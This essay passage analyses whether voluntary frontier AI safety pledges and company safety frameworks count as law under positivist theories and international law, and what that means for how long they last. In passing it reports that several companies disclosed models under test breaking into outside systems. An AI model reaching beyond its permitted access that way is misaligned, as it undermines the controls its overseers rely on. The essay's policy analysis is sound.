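# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments under positivist tests of law, and what their legal status predicts about how long they last

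## The commitments and the question of their legal status

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. The companies promise to look for serious dangers in those models, such as the ability to help someone build weapons, and to keep those dangers within limits. No legislature enacted these commitments, which companies have made since 2023, either jointly, usually at a government's invitation, or in their own policies.

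A prominent recent example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump also likened the document to a constitution and added, "I signed it as president" (Political Wire, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*, 2026).

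Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A constitution is a country's highest law, while people who call a promise morally binding usually mean that no court will enforce it. Is a promise like this one law, and does its legal status help predict how long it will last?

Legal positivists hold that what counts as law depends on social facts about its source, not on its merit. Their tests therefore bear on whether the commitments are law, but not on how long they last. Legislatures repeal statutes and states withdraw from treaties, so the common assumption that law lasts longer than promises needs evidence.

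### The four collective pledges

A collective pledge is a text that several AI companies endorse together. Four of them matter most.

| Pledge | Date | Companies | What the text contains | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; nine more by July 2024 | Eight practices, including security testing before release and protection of unreleased models against theft | President Biden's White House convened the companies and announced the text |
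| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen at first; more by February 2025 | A published safety framework, thresholds for intolerable risk, and in the extreme no development or deployment | The British and South Korean governments announced the text |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | President Trump hosted the companies and signed the text |
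| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Contributors include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten principles, among them human accountability and prudence at the frontier | King Charles convened the talks; people from government attended |

The 2023 commitments were mostly a list of good practices. The companies said they would have insiders and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a trained model), develop ways for users to tell when audio or images come from an AI, and research the risks AI poses to society. The commitments did not require a company to decide in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release.

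The Seoul text repeats the 2023 practices, more or less item by item, and adds the promise that has shaped the field since. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France, naming the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. That last commitment is probably the most demanding in any of the four pledges. The signatories were also more international than in 2023. The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China beside the large American developers. The British government had added more companies by 7 February 2025, according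 to the update log on its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The Seoul commitments do not fit easily into AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Its entry describes them as a document "proposed by a private-sector company" but "not yet enacted". The second phrase would suit a bill waiting for a vote, but the companies had already agreed to the commitments, and there was no further step to take.

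The Joint Commitment is shorter and focuses more on how a company organises itself. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. The core of the commitment is "four layers of controls and audits". First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that any problems they find are fixed. Recent incidents prompted the clause about break-ins. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts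 that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached outside systems.

Those present disagreed about what had been signed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as closer to complete, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories left room for the measures to become "laws or regulations" later, which suggests that they did not think they were already making law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, made a more basic objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), arguing that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended"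 is checking them against the company's own intentions.

The September text had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December 2026, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them, with SpaceX where the September reports had xAI. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, nevertheless writes of "binding deadlines", and a sentence or two later observes that nobody knows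 what will happen to a company that misses one. "Binding" in ordinary English can mean that a duty exists, that the duty is legal, or that somebody will punish a breach, and reporters and presidents switch between these meanings without noticing.

It is not even clear that the companies promised anything in the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles are that AI should serve people and the environment and that humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse, following the BBC, calls the companies "signatories", but the organisers do not. Ditchley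 Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to company participants who contributed to the principles, and quotes an OpenAI executive who says the company welcomes them, which suggests that OpenAI sees the document as someone else's. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, written for the King's charity, likewise thanks those who attended and contributed. If the companies only contributed, the principles are a statement of values with no promisor, and it would be hard to say who had broken them. LaCasse thought their binding nature "unclear", but legal force seems unlikely because Ditchley expressly disclaims any aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

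There are other voluntary arrangements besides these four. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the US government and leading AI companies met in August 2026 about a separate voluntary framework for official review of frontier models, and that the government kept the framework private.

### What a safety framework is

The other kind of commitment is the safety framework, a company's own published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by the time of the Seoul summit. In the Seoul pledge, sixteen companies promised to do what a few were already doing.

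Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the company will have specified protections in place before it releases the model. The dangerous ability is usually called a capability threshold.

In May 2025, for example, one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For models at that threshold, the policy required Anthropic to protect the weights well enough to stop most would-be thieves and to make the model resist persistent attempts to extract weapons advice. Anthropic tested new models before release to see how close they came to the threshold. It had not established that Claude Opus 4, released that month, had reached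 the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic controlled nearly all of this procedure. It chose which dangers to list and where to set the thresholds, and its own staff judged the test results. Because the policy is public, outsiders can read it and complain if the company departs from it. But a company that wrote its framework alone can usually change it without anyone else's agreement.

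METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Twelve is best taken as a minimum now, since a Californian statute began requiring frameworks from the largest developers in January 2026.

A company that joined the Seoul pledge promised to have a framework with thresholds that it would set itself. Much of the content of the collective promise is therefore in a dozen or so separate company frameworks.

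### Norms, validity and the two kinds of law

A norm is any standard for what someone ought to do. "Drive on the left" is a legal norm in Britain, and "don't push into the queue" is a social one. The Joint Commitment's line about partnering with an independent auditor is also a norm, and Trump in effect classed it as a moral one when he called the accord morally binding.

A rule is valid if it belongs to a legal system by that system's own criteria. A bill that only the US House of Representatives has passed is not valid federal law, however wise it may be, but it becomes valid if the Senate also passes it and the president signs it. Lawyers use the word *source* for a recognised way of making law, such as a statute, a treaty, custom or an authorised contract.

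On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the Joint Commitment and an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An executive order is a recognised way for a president to direct the executive branch, so the rule about vocabulary has legal force inside the government. The rules about keeping dangerous models under control are in the Joint Commitment, a document of no obvious legal type that the president published on his own social media platform (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). For a positivist, the importance of a rule's subject has no bearing on whether the rule is law, even though most people would think controlling dangerous models more important than vocabulary.

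Still, a signed text with named parties looks at least a little like a contract, and contracts create legal duties. A legislature can also pass a statute that requires companies to comply with a standard that is not itself law. Such a statute gives the standard legal effect without turning it into law.

Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Soft law states standards of conduct without being legally binding, as do the AI principles that OECD member governments adopted in 2019. International lawyers mostly use the term "soft law" for texts that states negotiate, and some would hesitate to apply it to a private firm's promise, but the definition is broad enough to cover one. All four collective pledges look like soft law. Mascellino reported, for example, that the Joint Commitment creates no new regulatory requirements.

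The lack of an enforcement mechanism is weaker evidence for that classification than it first appears, since a parking rule is still valid in a town with no traffic wardens. Positivists have disagreed about how far law depends on sanctions, and it would be a mistake to settle that question by definition here.

### Three parts of durability

A commitment's durability also has three parts: its text stays in force, its content is not weakened, and people follow it when that means giving something up.

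Staying in force is the easiest part to check. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, has never lapsed. A company would meet the second part if it promised in 2025 to bring in outside testers before every major release and its 2028 policy still contained that promise with no new exceptions. The third part needs a different kind of test, such as whether a company that finds its new model has crossed a threshold holds the launch back for three months to finish the safeguards while a competitor goes ahead.

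A commitment's text, its substance and compliance with it do not always last equally long. In 2018 Google published a set of AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it issued a revised version under the same name without the list, so a test that looked only at whether the text had survived would count the commitment as intact. Japan, Italy and Germany were all parties to the Kellogg–Briand Pact when they invaded Manchuria, Ethiopia and Poland, and its wording had not been weakened beforehand. A company could also withdraw its framework while its engineers kept running the same tests out of habit or prudence.

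Counting withdrawals overstates how long a commitment lasts when whoever made it is free to rewrite it. The Seoul pledge is especially prone to this problem because a company can loosen the thresholds in its own framework while the collective text stays as it was in May 2024.

Weakening is also harder to judge than withdrawal. The Seoul signatories said that their approaches might evolve with the science, and a company may relax a threshold because better tests showed that it was set in the wrong place. A workable criterion is to count a commitment as weakened if the new version permits conduct that the old one ruled out, even if the change was sensible. The company's reasons are worth examining separately, but they should not decide whether the promise lasted.

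Much of what companies promise costs them little. Hiring an auditor by 31 December, for example, is a small expense for firms of this size. The larger cost would come later, if the auditor reported that a control had failed on a model the company was about to sell. We could learn little about what companies would do then from a record of their hiring auditors on time.

Legal form might affect some aspects of durability and have little effect on others. Repealing a statute takes a legislative majority, whereas a company can replace a policy on its website in an afternoon, so one would expect laws to stay in force longer and be harder to weaken quietly. It is less clear that legal status helps when compliance is burdensome, since a valid statute can go unenforced for years.

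## What legal positivists require before a rule counts as law

Legal positivists agree that social facts settle what the law is, but they disagree about which facts. The English jurist Austin stated the shared view in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832): "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another."

The theories are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a company publishes a promise not to release any model that could significantly help an untrained person make a biological weapon until it has safeguards that prevent this. Nobody paid for the promise and no statute required it. A year later the company has such a model, the safeguards are late and a competitor is about to launch. Most people would think the company ought to keep its word. Whether the promise created a rule of law is a separate question, which the main positivists would answer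 by different reasoning.

### Austin: commands backed by sanctions

Austin defined law as a kind of command. I command you if I tell you that I want something done and have both the power and the purpose to harm you if you don't do it. Austin called the threatened harm a sanction, and to him having a duty meant only being exposed to that harm. A command is a law if it requires a general course of conduct rather than a single act. Positive law, or law in the strict sense, consists of the laws that come directly or indirectly from a sovereign, a person or body that most of a society obeys and that does not itself obey anyone else.

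The company's promise fails this test because a command needs two parties. Austin concluded that a man who sets a law for himself has only formed an intention. He may plan to punish himself if he breaks his rule, but whether he does depends on his own will. Similarly, if a company's policy says executives will lose their bonuses for releasing a dangerous model too early, the people who wrote that penalty can waive it.

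Austin used the term "positive morality" for rules that people impose on each other without political authority, or that public opinion alone enforces. "Positive" means only that humans made the rules, not that they are good. His examples include the law of honour, the law of fashion and much of international law. If the public expects AI companies to keep their safety promises and thinks badly of those that don't, that expectation is positive morality. So is a "morally binding" accord, as President Trump described the Joint Commitment.

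A commitment described as voluntary could still meet Austin's test for law. He counts a polite request as a command if the person making it is able and willing to harm those who refuse, and the smallest chance of the smallest harm is enough. If a government invited companies to sign a safety pledge and intended to investigate any that declined, the invitation would be a command. It would probably not be a law, since signing is a single act. For the pledge itself to be law, the threat would have to cover keeping the promises afterwards.

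Austin also accepted that private people can make law when they use legal rights that the sovereign has given them. He considered such law an indirect command of the sovereign because the state stands ready to enforce it. A contract between the company and one of its suppliers would qualify. The safety promise would not qualify in England, where a promise for someone else's benefit generally needs consideration, roughly something given in return. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, had ruled that a moral obligation was consideration enough. Austin objected that almost anything could pass for a moral obligation, so a judge could enforce whatever he pleased. Mansfield's view would have made the gap between morally and legally binding pledges much narrower, but English courts abandoned it in 1840.

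Few legal philosophers now accept Austin's theory. Some laws, such as those that let people marry, do not order anyone to do anything. And judges have a legal duty to apply the law even where nobody would punish them for failing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* points out. The theory is also no help in finding out whether treaties last longer than pledges. States have no common sovereign above them, so Austin has to put treaties in the same category as the company's promise.

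### Kelsen: authorisation by a higher norm

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) also thought that sanctions were central to law, but he denied that power alone could create a legal duty. In his view, a norm is valid if a higher norm authorised someone to create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a corporation's by-law. The by-law is valid because the legislature gave the corporation the power to make it, and the constitution gave the legislature its own powers. That constitution was made in the way an earlier constitution laid down.

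The chain of authorisation ends at the first constitution, which no law authorised. Kelsen argued that anyone who treats the later norms as binding must presuppose a "basic norm" that people ought to obey the first constitution. Presupposing this norm does not require endorsing it, so an anarchist can describe what French law requires without thinking that anyone should obey it.

Contracts meet Kelsen's test for law. A legislature authorises people to bind themselves by agreement, and when two firms use that authority, the duties they create are legal norms that apply to two parties. Kelsen described such a transaction as a law-creating act. By his test, private companies routinely make law, so a safety commitment is not disqualified as law just because a private company made it.

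It is hard to find a higher norm that authorises the promise made by the company in our example. Contract law authorises agreements, but the company made its promise to the public at large, and nobody in particular has accepted it. Company law allows a board to make rules for its staff, so if the board adopts the promise as internal policy, an engineer who releases the model against that policy may well breach a legal duty to the employer. But the board can change the policy, and the public is not a party to the arrangement. Kelsen also held that a legal norm is essentially an instruction to officials to apply a sanction in certain circumstances. The promise alone contains no such instruction, so one would have to find another norm that directs a court to sanction the company if it releases the model.

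This answer could differ between countries, because legal systems differ in which promises they authorise people to make binding. Scots law, unlike English law, gives effect to some promises that nobody has accepted. We therefore have to research a particular legal system to find out whether it contains what Kelsen's theory requires.

Tracing who authorised a rule does not always show which legal system it belongs to. The British Parliament passed the act that created Canada's 1982 constitution, so if authorisation were all that mattered, Canadian and English law would be parts of one system with one basic norm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that English law does not bind Canadians, and that Canada's constitution would be unaffected if Britain tried to repeal the act. A test based only on authorisation seems to lack some reference to what Canadian officials accept as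 law.

### Hart: rules about rules

In chapter 5 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagines a society with only primary rules, which tell people what they must and must not do. Such a society would have trouble settling doubts about what its rules are, changing them deliberately, or deciding whether someone has broken one. Developed legal systems deal with these problems through secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones. Rules of change let people make and repeal rules, and rules of adjudication authorize some people to decide whether someone has broken one. The most important secondary rule is the rule of recognition, which sets out the features that make something a rule of the system, such as enactment by a particular legislature.

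A very simple rule of recognition might refer people to a list carved on a public monument. For Hart, the crucial step is people coming to treat the inscription as the proper way to settle doubts about the rules, rather than the carving itself. The company in our example has done the equivalent of carving by publishing its rule. Publication makes the promise easier to check, but publication would become a source of law only if officials began to treat company websites as places where law is found.

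The following chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, shows how lawyers trace a rule's validity. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid if the council made it under a minister's order. The order is valid if a statute empowered the minister to make it, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart thought that this last rule was neither valid nor invalid, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. The chain ends with the observable fact that British officials use the rule. Kelsen ended it with a presupposition instead, which is the main difference between them for our purposes. Hart's account fits Canada better, because Canadian officials have their own practice of identifying law.

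The company's promise cannot be traced in the same way, because no statute, order or precedent gives a company the power to make law by announcing how it will behave. Hart, like Kelsen, whom he cites, regards making a contract as a limited exercise of legislative power by private individuals. He also remarks in passing that a simple power-conferring rule underlies the moral institution of promising. This helps explain why the company seems to have changed something by promising. It has used a power that anyone has to take on a new obligation. But the rule that gives it this power is moral or social, and a court will not necessarily recognize it.

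Enforcement matters much less in Hart's account than in Austin's. According to *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a particular rule can be valid even if most people disobey it, unless the system has a rule under which long-neglected laws lapse. A judge who calls a rule valid is giving a reason for a decision, not predicting that anyone will enforce the rule. But people must generally obey the system as a whole, because a legal system that everyone ignores has ceased to exist. Hart would therefore have considered it irrelevant that nobody announced a way of enforcing the Joint Commitment. The accord isn't law because no rule of recognition identifies it as law. For the same reason, a company's safety promise wouldn't become law even if the company kept it perfectly for twenty years.

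In his tenth chapter, Hart rejected Austin's view that international law was a kind of morality. States that complain of a breach usually cite treaties and precedents, and seldom appeal to conscience. Many of the rules, such as those on the width of territorial waters, settle questions that have no moral answer. Hart also thought the rules could be binding without organised sanctions, because states accepted them as binding. But he thought international law lacked a legislature, courts that states were obliged to appear before, and a rule of recognition. EJIL: Talk!'s *International Law: System or Set?* takes up his description of its rules as "not a system but a set".

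Hart's description of international law as primitive has long annoyed international lawyers. Jeremy Waldron, in *International Law: 'A Relatively Small and Unimportant' Part of Jurisprudence?*, calls Hart's chapter on the subject a "frustrating combination of insight and obtuseness", insightful about sovereignty and sanctions but obtuse about secondary rules. Lefkowitz (2017), in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, replies that critics have misread Hart, and that he called international law primitive largely because it lacks specialised officials who identify, change and apply the rules for everybody else. This is a plausible account of what Hart meant. Still, international lawyers now routinely begin from the list of sources in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and that practice looks rather like a rule of recognition at work. The dispute doesn't affect the status of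 treaties, which are law on either view.

Even if a set of rules can be law without a rule of recognition, Hart would probably have denied that a dozen AI companies create a small legal order simply by accepting the same safety rules. He thought that international law deserved its name because its content, which includes treaties, claims, debts and compensation, is closer to that of domestic law than the content of any other social rules is. A shared practice of testing models before release is more like the custom of a trade. Companies may accept it as a binding social rule, but Hart did not think that every accepted rule was a legal one.

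### Raz: sources and authority

Joseph Raz (1939–2022), whom Hart taught at Oxford, defended a stricter version of positivism. Under his sources thesis, people must be able to identify the law from social facts alone, without moral argument. Raz based this on the purpose of authority, which he illustrated with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator considers the reasons on both sides and announces a decision, which the parties are then supposed to act on instead of the original reasons. They can do this only if they can tell what the arbitrator decided without arguing the whole dispute again.

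Raz holds that law claims this kind of authority over the people subject to it. The claim may be false, because a legal system can be too unjust or incompetent to have real authority. But on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, law must at least be capable of having authority. It would not be capable of this if people had to work out what would be just or wise before they knew what the law required.

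The company's promise is not law in Raz's sense, because the company claims no authority over anyone else. It has told the public what it intends to do, but its promise does not bind a competitor that is about to launch.

The wording of a promise also matters under Raz's argument. If the company had promised only to withhold any model that was "too dangerous", its managers would have to decide how much danger was too much, which is the question the promise was meant to settle. If it had instead promised to withhold any model with which more than one in ten untrained volunteers could complete a specified laboratory task, the managers might dislike the result, but they could not avoid it by reopening the argument about risk. Neither promise is law, but only the second could settle the question in advance, as Raz thought legal rules do.

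Raz accounted for the many laws that use words like "reasonable" and "unfair". He argued that such words direct courts to use moral judgement and that the courts' decisions then become new sources, so the law gradually becomes more definite. When a company's framework refers to unacceptable risk, the company itself usually decides what the term means and can change that meaning next year.

Raz's version is called exclusive positivism. Inclusive positivists, such as Jules Coleman and Wil Waluchow, agree that law depends on social sources but think those sources can make morality part of the test for law. The US Constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual" punishment, so on their view a punishment's cruelty can affect whether it is lawful. Exclusive positivists reply that this clause requires judges to consult morality but does not make morality law. Both camps reach the same result for the company's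 promise. Inclusive positivists would count its moral importance only if a recognised source made moral importance a criterion of validity for promises like this one, and such a source is unlikely to exist.

### State consent is a separate test

International lawyers often use "positivism" more narrowly than legal philosophers do, to mean that rules of international law exist only because states have agreed to them. Collins (2013), in *Classical Legal Positivism in International Law Revisited*, describes how standard histories connect the rise of positivism in the nineteenth century with the growing importance of state sovereignty.

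The best-known statement of this consent-based positivism comes from the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the *Lotus*, a French mail steamer, collided with a Turkish coal ship in the Aegean, killing eight people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its French officer of the watch, Demons, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments took the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

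France argued that Turkey could prosecute only if it could point to a rule of international law that allowed it to, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges divided equally in 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court reasoned that the rules that bind states come from "their own free will", and therefore "restrictions upon the independence of States" cannot be presumed. Under what lawyers call the Lotus principle, a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit.

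The judgment is less absolute than the slogan because, in the same passage, the Court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The Court also said that states express their will through treaties and through "usages generally accepted" as law, and general acceptance is not the same as the consent of every state.

Two jurists of the period developed the idea more systematically. Lassa Oppenheim, whose 1905 treatise became the standard English work, based international law on the common consent of states. He held that a new state joining the international community had to accept the existing rules and could not choose among them. The Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the judges in the *Lotus* case, traced all international rules to agreements between states, express in treaties and tacit in custom. He argued that the principle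 that states must keep their agreements has to be assumed, and he did not try to derive it from a further agreement.

Neither Kelsen nor Hart makes consent a condition of law, even in international affairs. For Kelsen, a treaty binds its parties because a prior norm of customary law requires states to keep their treaties, and that norm binds states whether or not they agreed to it. Kelsen wrote extensively on international law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* notes, and argued against Austin that it does have sanctions, in the form of war and reprisals.

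Hart rejected the consent theory because a promise can create an obligation only if a rule already binds people to keep their promises, and that rule cannot get its force from a promise. The theory also fits the facts badly. When Iraq became independent in 1932 and Israel in 1948, other states treated both as bound by the general rules of international law from the start, without waiting for their consent.

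Requiring consent hardly makes sense in domestic law, since a parliament does not need a company's agreement to regulate it. So if a consent-based positivist concludes that a company's promise is not international law because no state agreed to be bound by it, that conclusion has no bearing on whether the promise might have legal force in Britain or California. Whether a company can make international law at all is a further problem. The claim that AI pledges are not law "on a positivist view" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which positivist's view and which legal system.

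### D'Aspremont's defence of formal tests

Many international lawyers have become impatient with positivist tests of law. Guidelines, codes and declarations from states and companies often change behaviour more than some treaties do, so refusing to call them law can seem pedantic. Some scholars have proposed that a norm is law if people in fact adjust their conduct to it. By that test, a company's voluntary safety commitment would start to look like law once the company's engineers began delaying models because of it.

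Jean d'Aspremont argued against the trend of treating informal norms as law in *Formalism and the Sources of International Law* (2011). He held that formal tests should settle whether something is a rule of international law, but need not settle how to interpret it. If everything that influences behaviour counts as law, lawyers can no longer distinguish law from market pressure, habit or good advice. They also cannot say that a powerful actor has broken the law rather than failed to meet expectations, and people who are supposed to obey the law cannot tell in advance what binds them. D'Aspremont did not object to scholars studying informal norms, provided they did not call them law.

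D'Aspremont follows Hart in holding that the formal tests for law rest on the practice of those who apply it. For international law, this group includes international judges, domestic courts and other bodies that regularly decide whether a rule is a legal one. He is uneasy about asking whether the parties to a text intended to create legal obligations, though international lawyers use this test all the time. Intentions are hard to observe and easy to reconstruct afterwards, so he would rather rely on signs in the written text.

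Green, in *The Precarious Rationality of International Law*, challenges the idea that a rule of recognition, made up of officials' agreement about formal sources, determines the content of international law. He argues that, depending on what the rule is supposed to do, the idea either makes metaphysical claims that nobody can support or conflicts with lawyers' continuing disagreement about the formal sources. This is a serious problem for using formal tests to settle hard cases, such as how much state practice is enough to create a custom. It matters less for the company's promise, because a statement on a company's website would not be on any list of sources that lawyers drew up.

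### Five questions to ask of any commitment

These theories suggest five questions, though not a single positivist test. A lawyer can ask these questions about a treaty, a contract or a pledge without first deciding which theorist was right.

1. Did the author have the capacity to make law?
2. Was a recognised source used?
3. Was a legal obligation intended?
4. Can the content be ascertained?
5. Do officials of a working legal system apply it?

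The first two requirements come mainly from Kelsen and Hart. Intention matters most to positivists who base international law on agreement. Raz and d'Aspremont, for different reasons, insist that people must be able to find out what a rule is. The question about officials comes from Hart, though Austin would have asked whether they punish people who break the rule.

The table applies the questions to a treaty, a contract and a pledge. The treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The contract is a hypothetical but ordinary one, in which an AI company rents a fixed amount of computing power from a data-centre operator for five years. The pledge is the one sixteen companies made at Seoul in May 2024.

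| Question | Chemical Weapons Convention | Computing contract | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes. States can make treaties. | Yes. Contract law gives companies this power. | In part. Companies can make contracts, but not general law. |
| Source | Yes, a treaty. | Yes, an authorised contract. | No. It is a text that two governments announced. |
| Intention | Yes. States ratified it as a treaty. | Yes. Each side expects to be able to sue. | Probably not. The text calls its commitments voluntary. |
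| Content | Mostly. It lists many chemicals by name. | Mostly. It fixes quantities, dates and prices. | In part. The duty to publish a framework is clear, but companies set their own thresholds. |
| Officials | Yes. International inspectors and national authorities apply it. | Yes. Courts can award damages. | No. Courts do not treat it as a source of law. |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake because the requirements do not all matter equally. A text without capacity or a recognised source is not law, however precise it is. Intention matters for treaties and contracts because people make them by agreement, but custom can become law without anyone intending to legislate. Clarity is a matter of degree, and many valid statutes are obscure. Officials must generally operate the system to which a rule belongs but, following Hart's point about by-laws and disobedience, they need not have enforced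 that particular rule.

The word "voluntary" in the Seoul text does not by itself show that the commitments create no legal duty. The company in the table chose freely to rent computing power, but once it has signed the contract it is legally bound to pay. "Voluntary" can mean that a company was free not to make a commitment or that it remains free not to keep it, and only the second meaning excludes a legal duty. The Seoul signatories probably meant the second, since the text has none of the usual marks of a contract, such as a governing law or a remedy for breach.

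The Seoul pledge is not law because of the form its signatories chose. Google and Samsung could each have signed a contract with a safety institute that obliged them to withhold a model above a stated threshold and to pay a large sum if they released it. Contract law would have given that obligation a recognised source, and a court could have applied it. Companies that wanted to make at least some of the pledge's promises legally binding would not need to wait for a legislature.

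## Whether a company's pledge can be international law

A contract with a safety institute would be law in one country, such as Britain or South Korea. The Seoul pledge looks more international, because two governments announced it and its signatories have their headquarters on three continents. Could it be international law?

Lawyers usually start with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which directs the Court to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. Judicial decisions and scholars' writings come last, as aids to working out what the rules are. Drafters wrote this list in 1920 for the Court's predecessor (International Court of Justice, 2019).

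### What international law lets companies do

International legal personality is the capacity to have rights and duties directly under international law. States have it in full, but other bodies can have it in part. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations had enough to claim compensation for the murder of its mediator in Jerusalem. Individuals also have some, since a person who commits genocide breaches international law even if local law allows it.

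Companies also have limited rights under international law. Many investment treaties let a foreign company take the state where it invested to an international tribunal. But states wrote those treaties, and being able to sue under one does not make a company a lawmaker.

The Statute of the International Court of Justice provides that "only states may be parties in cases before the Court". This is limited evidence that international law excludes companies, because the rule covers only who may be a party in one court. Individuals can't be parties there either, yet international law prohibits them from committing war crimes.

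States can give a company's undertaking international legal force by treaty. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed must undertake to follow the treaty's mining rules and to accept the control of the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body. It then signs a contract with the Authority, and an international tribunal can hear disputes about the contract. States have agreed on no similar treaty for frontier AI, so a company's pledge would have to qualify under one of the general sources of international law.

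### Treaties and the oil company that wanted one

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as an international agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title. The Seoul pledge is in writing and is arguably an agreement, but its parties are companies and nothing in it suggests that international law governs it, so it is not a treaty in the Convention's sense. The Convention leaves room for agreements outside its definition, including oral ones and those with other subjects of international law, so this does not prove that the pledge has no legal force.

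President Trump signed the Joint Commitment alongside the six companies, which raises the question of whether a government's participation can make a company's pledge international law. The leading case on agreements between a government and a company is the International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952).

In 1932 Iran decided to cancel a British company's oil concession. Britain complained to the Council of the League of Nations, which appointed a rapporteur to help settle the dispute. The company and the Iranian government signed a new concession in April 1933, the rapporteur reported it to the Council, and both governments said they were satisfied. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, and Britain took the company's case to the Court.

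Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only over disputes about treaties it accepted after September 1932. Britain therefore argued that the 1933 concession had a "double character", as both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. The Court rejected this by nine votes to five, finding that the document was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to the contract, and Iran could not demand anything from Britain under it. The League had helped with the negotiations and its Council had placed the contract in its records, but neither fact made the contract a treaty.

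*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro* notes that the League had taken an interest in the preparation of the contract and that the British government owned most of the company's shares. This involvement did not persuade the majority that the contract was a treaty. The British and South Korean governments did less for the Seoul pledge, announcing a text in which neither promised the other anything. A president signed the Joint Commitment, but no second state took part, so on the Court's reasoning it could at most be a contract between a government and some companies.

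### Contracts that borrow international law

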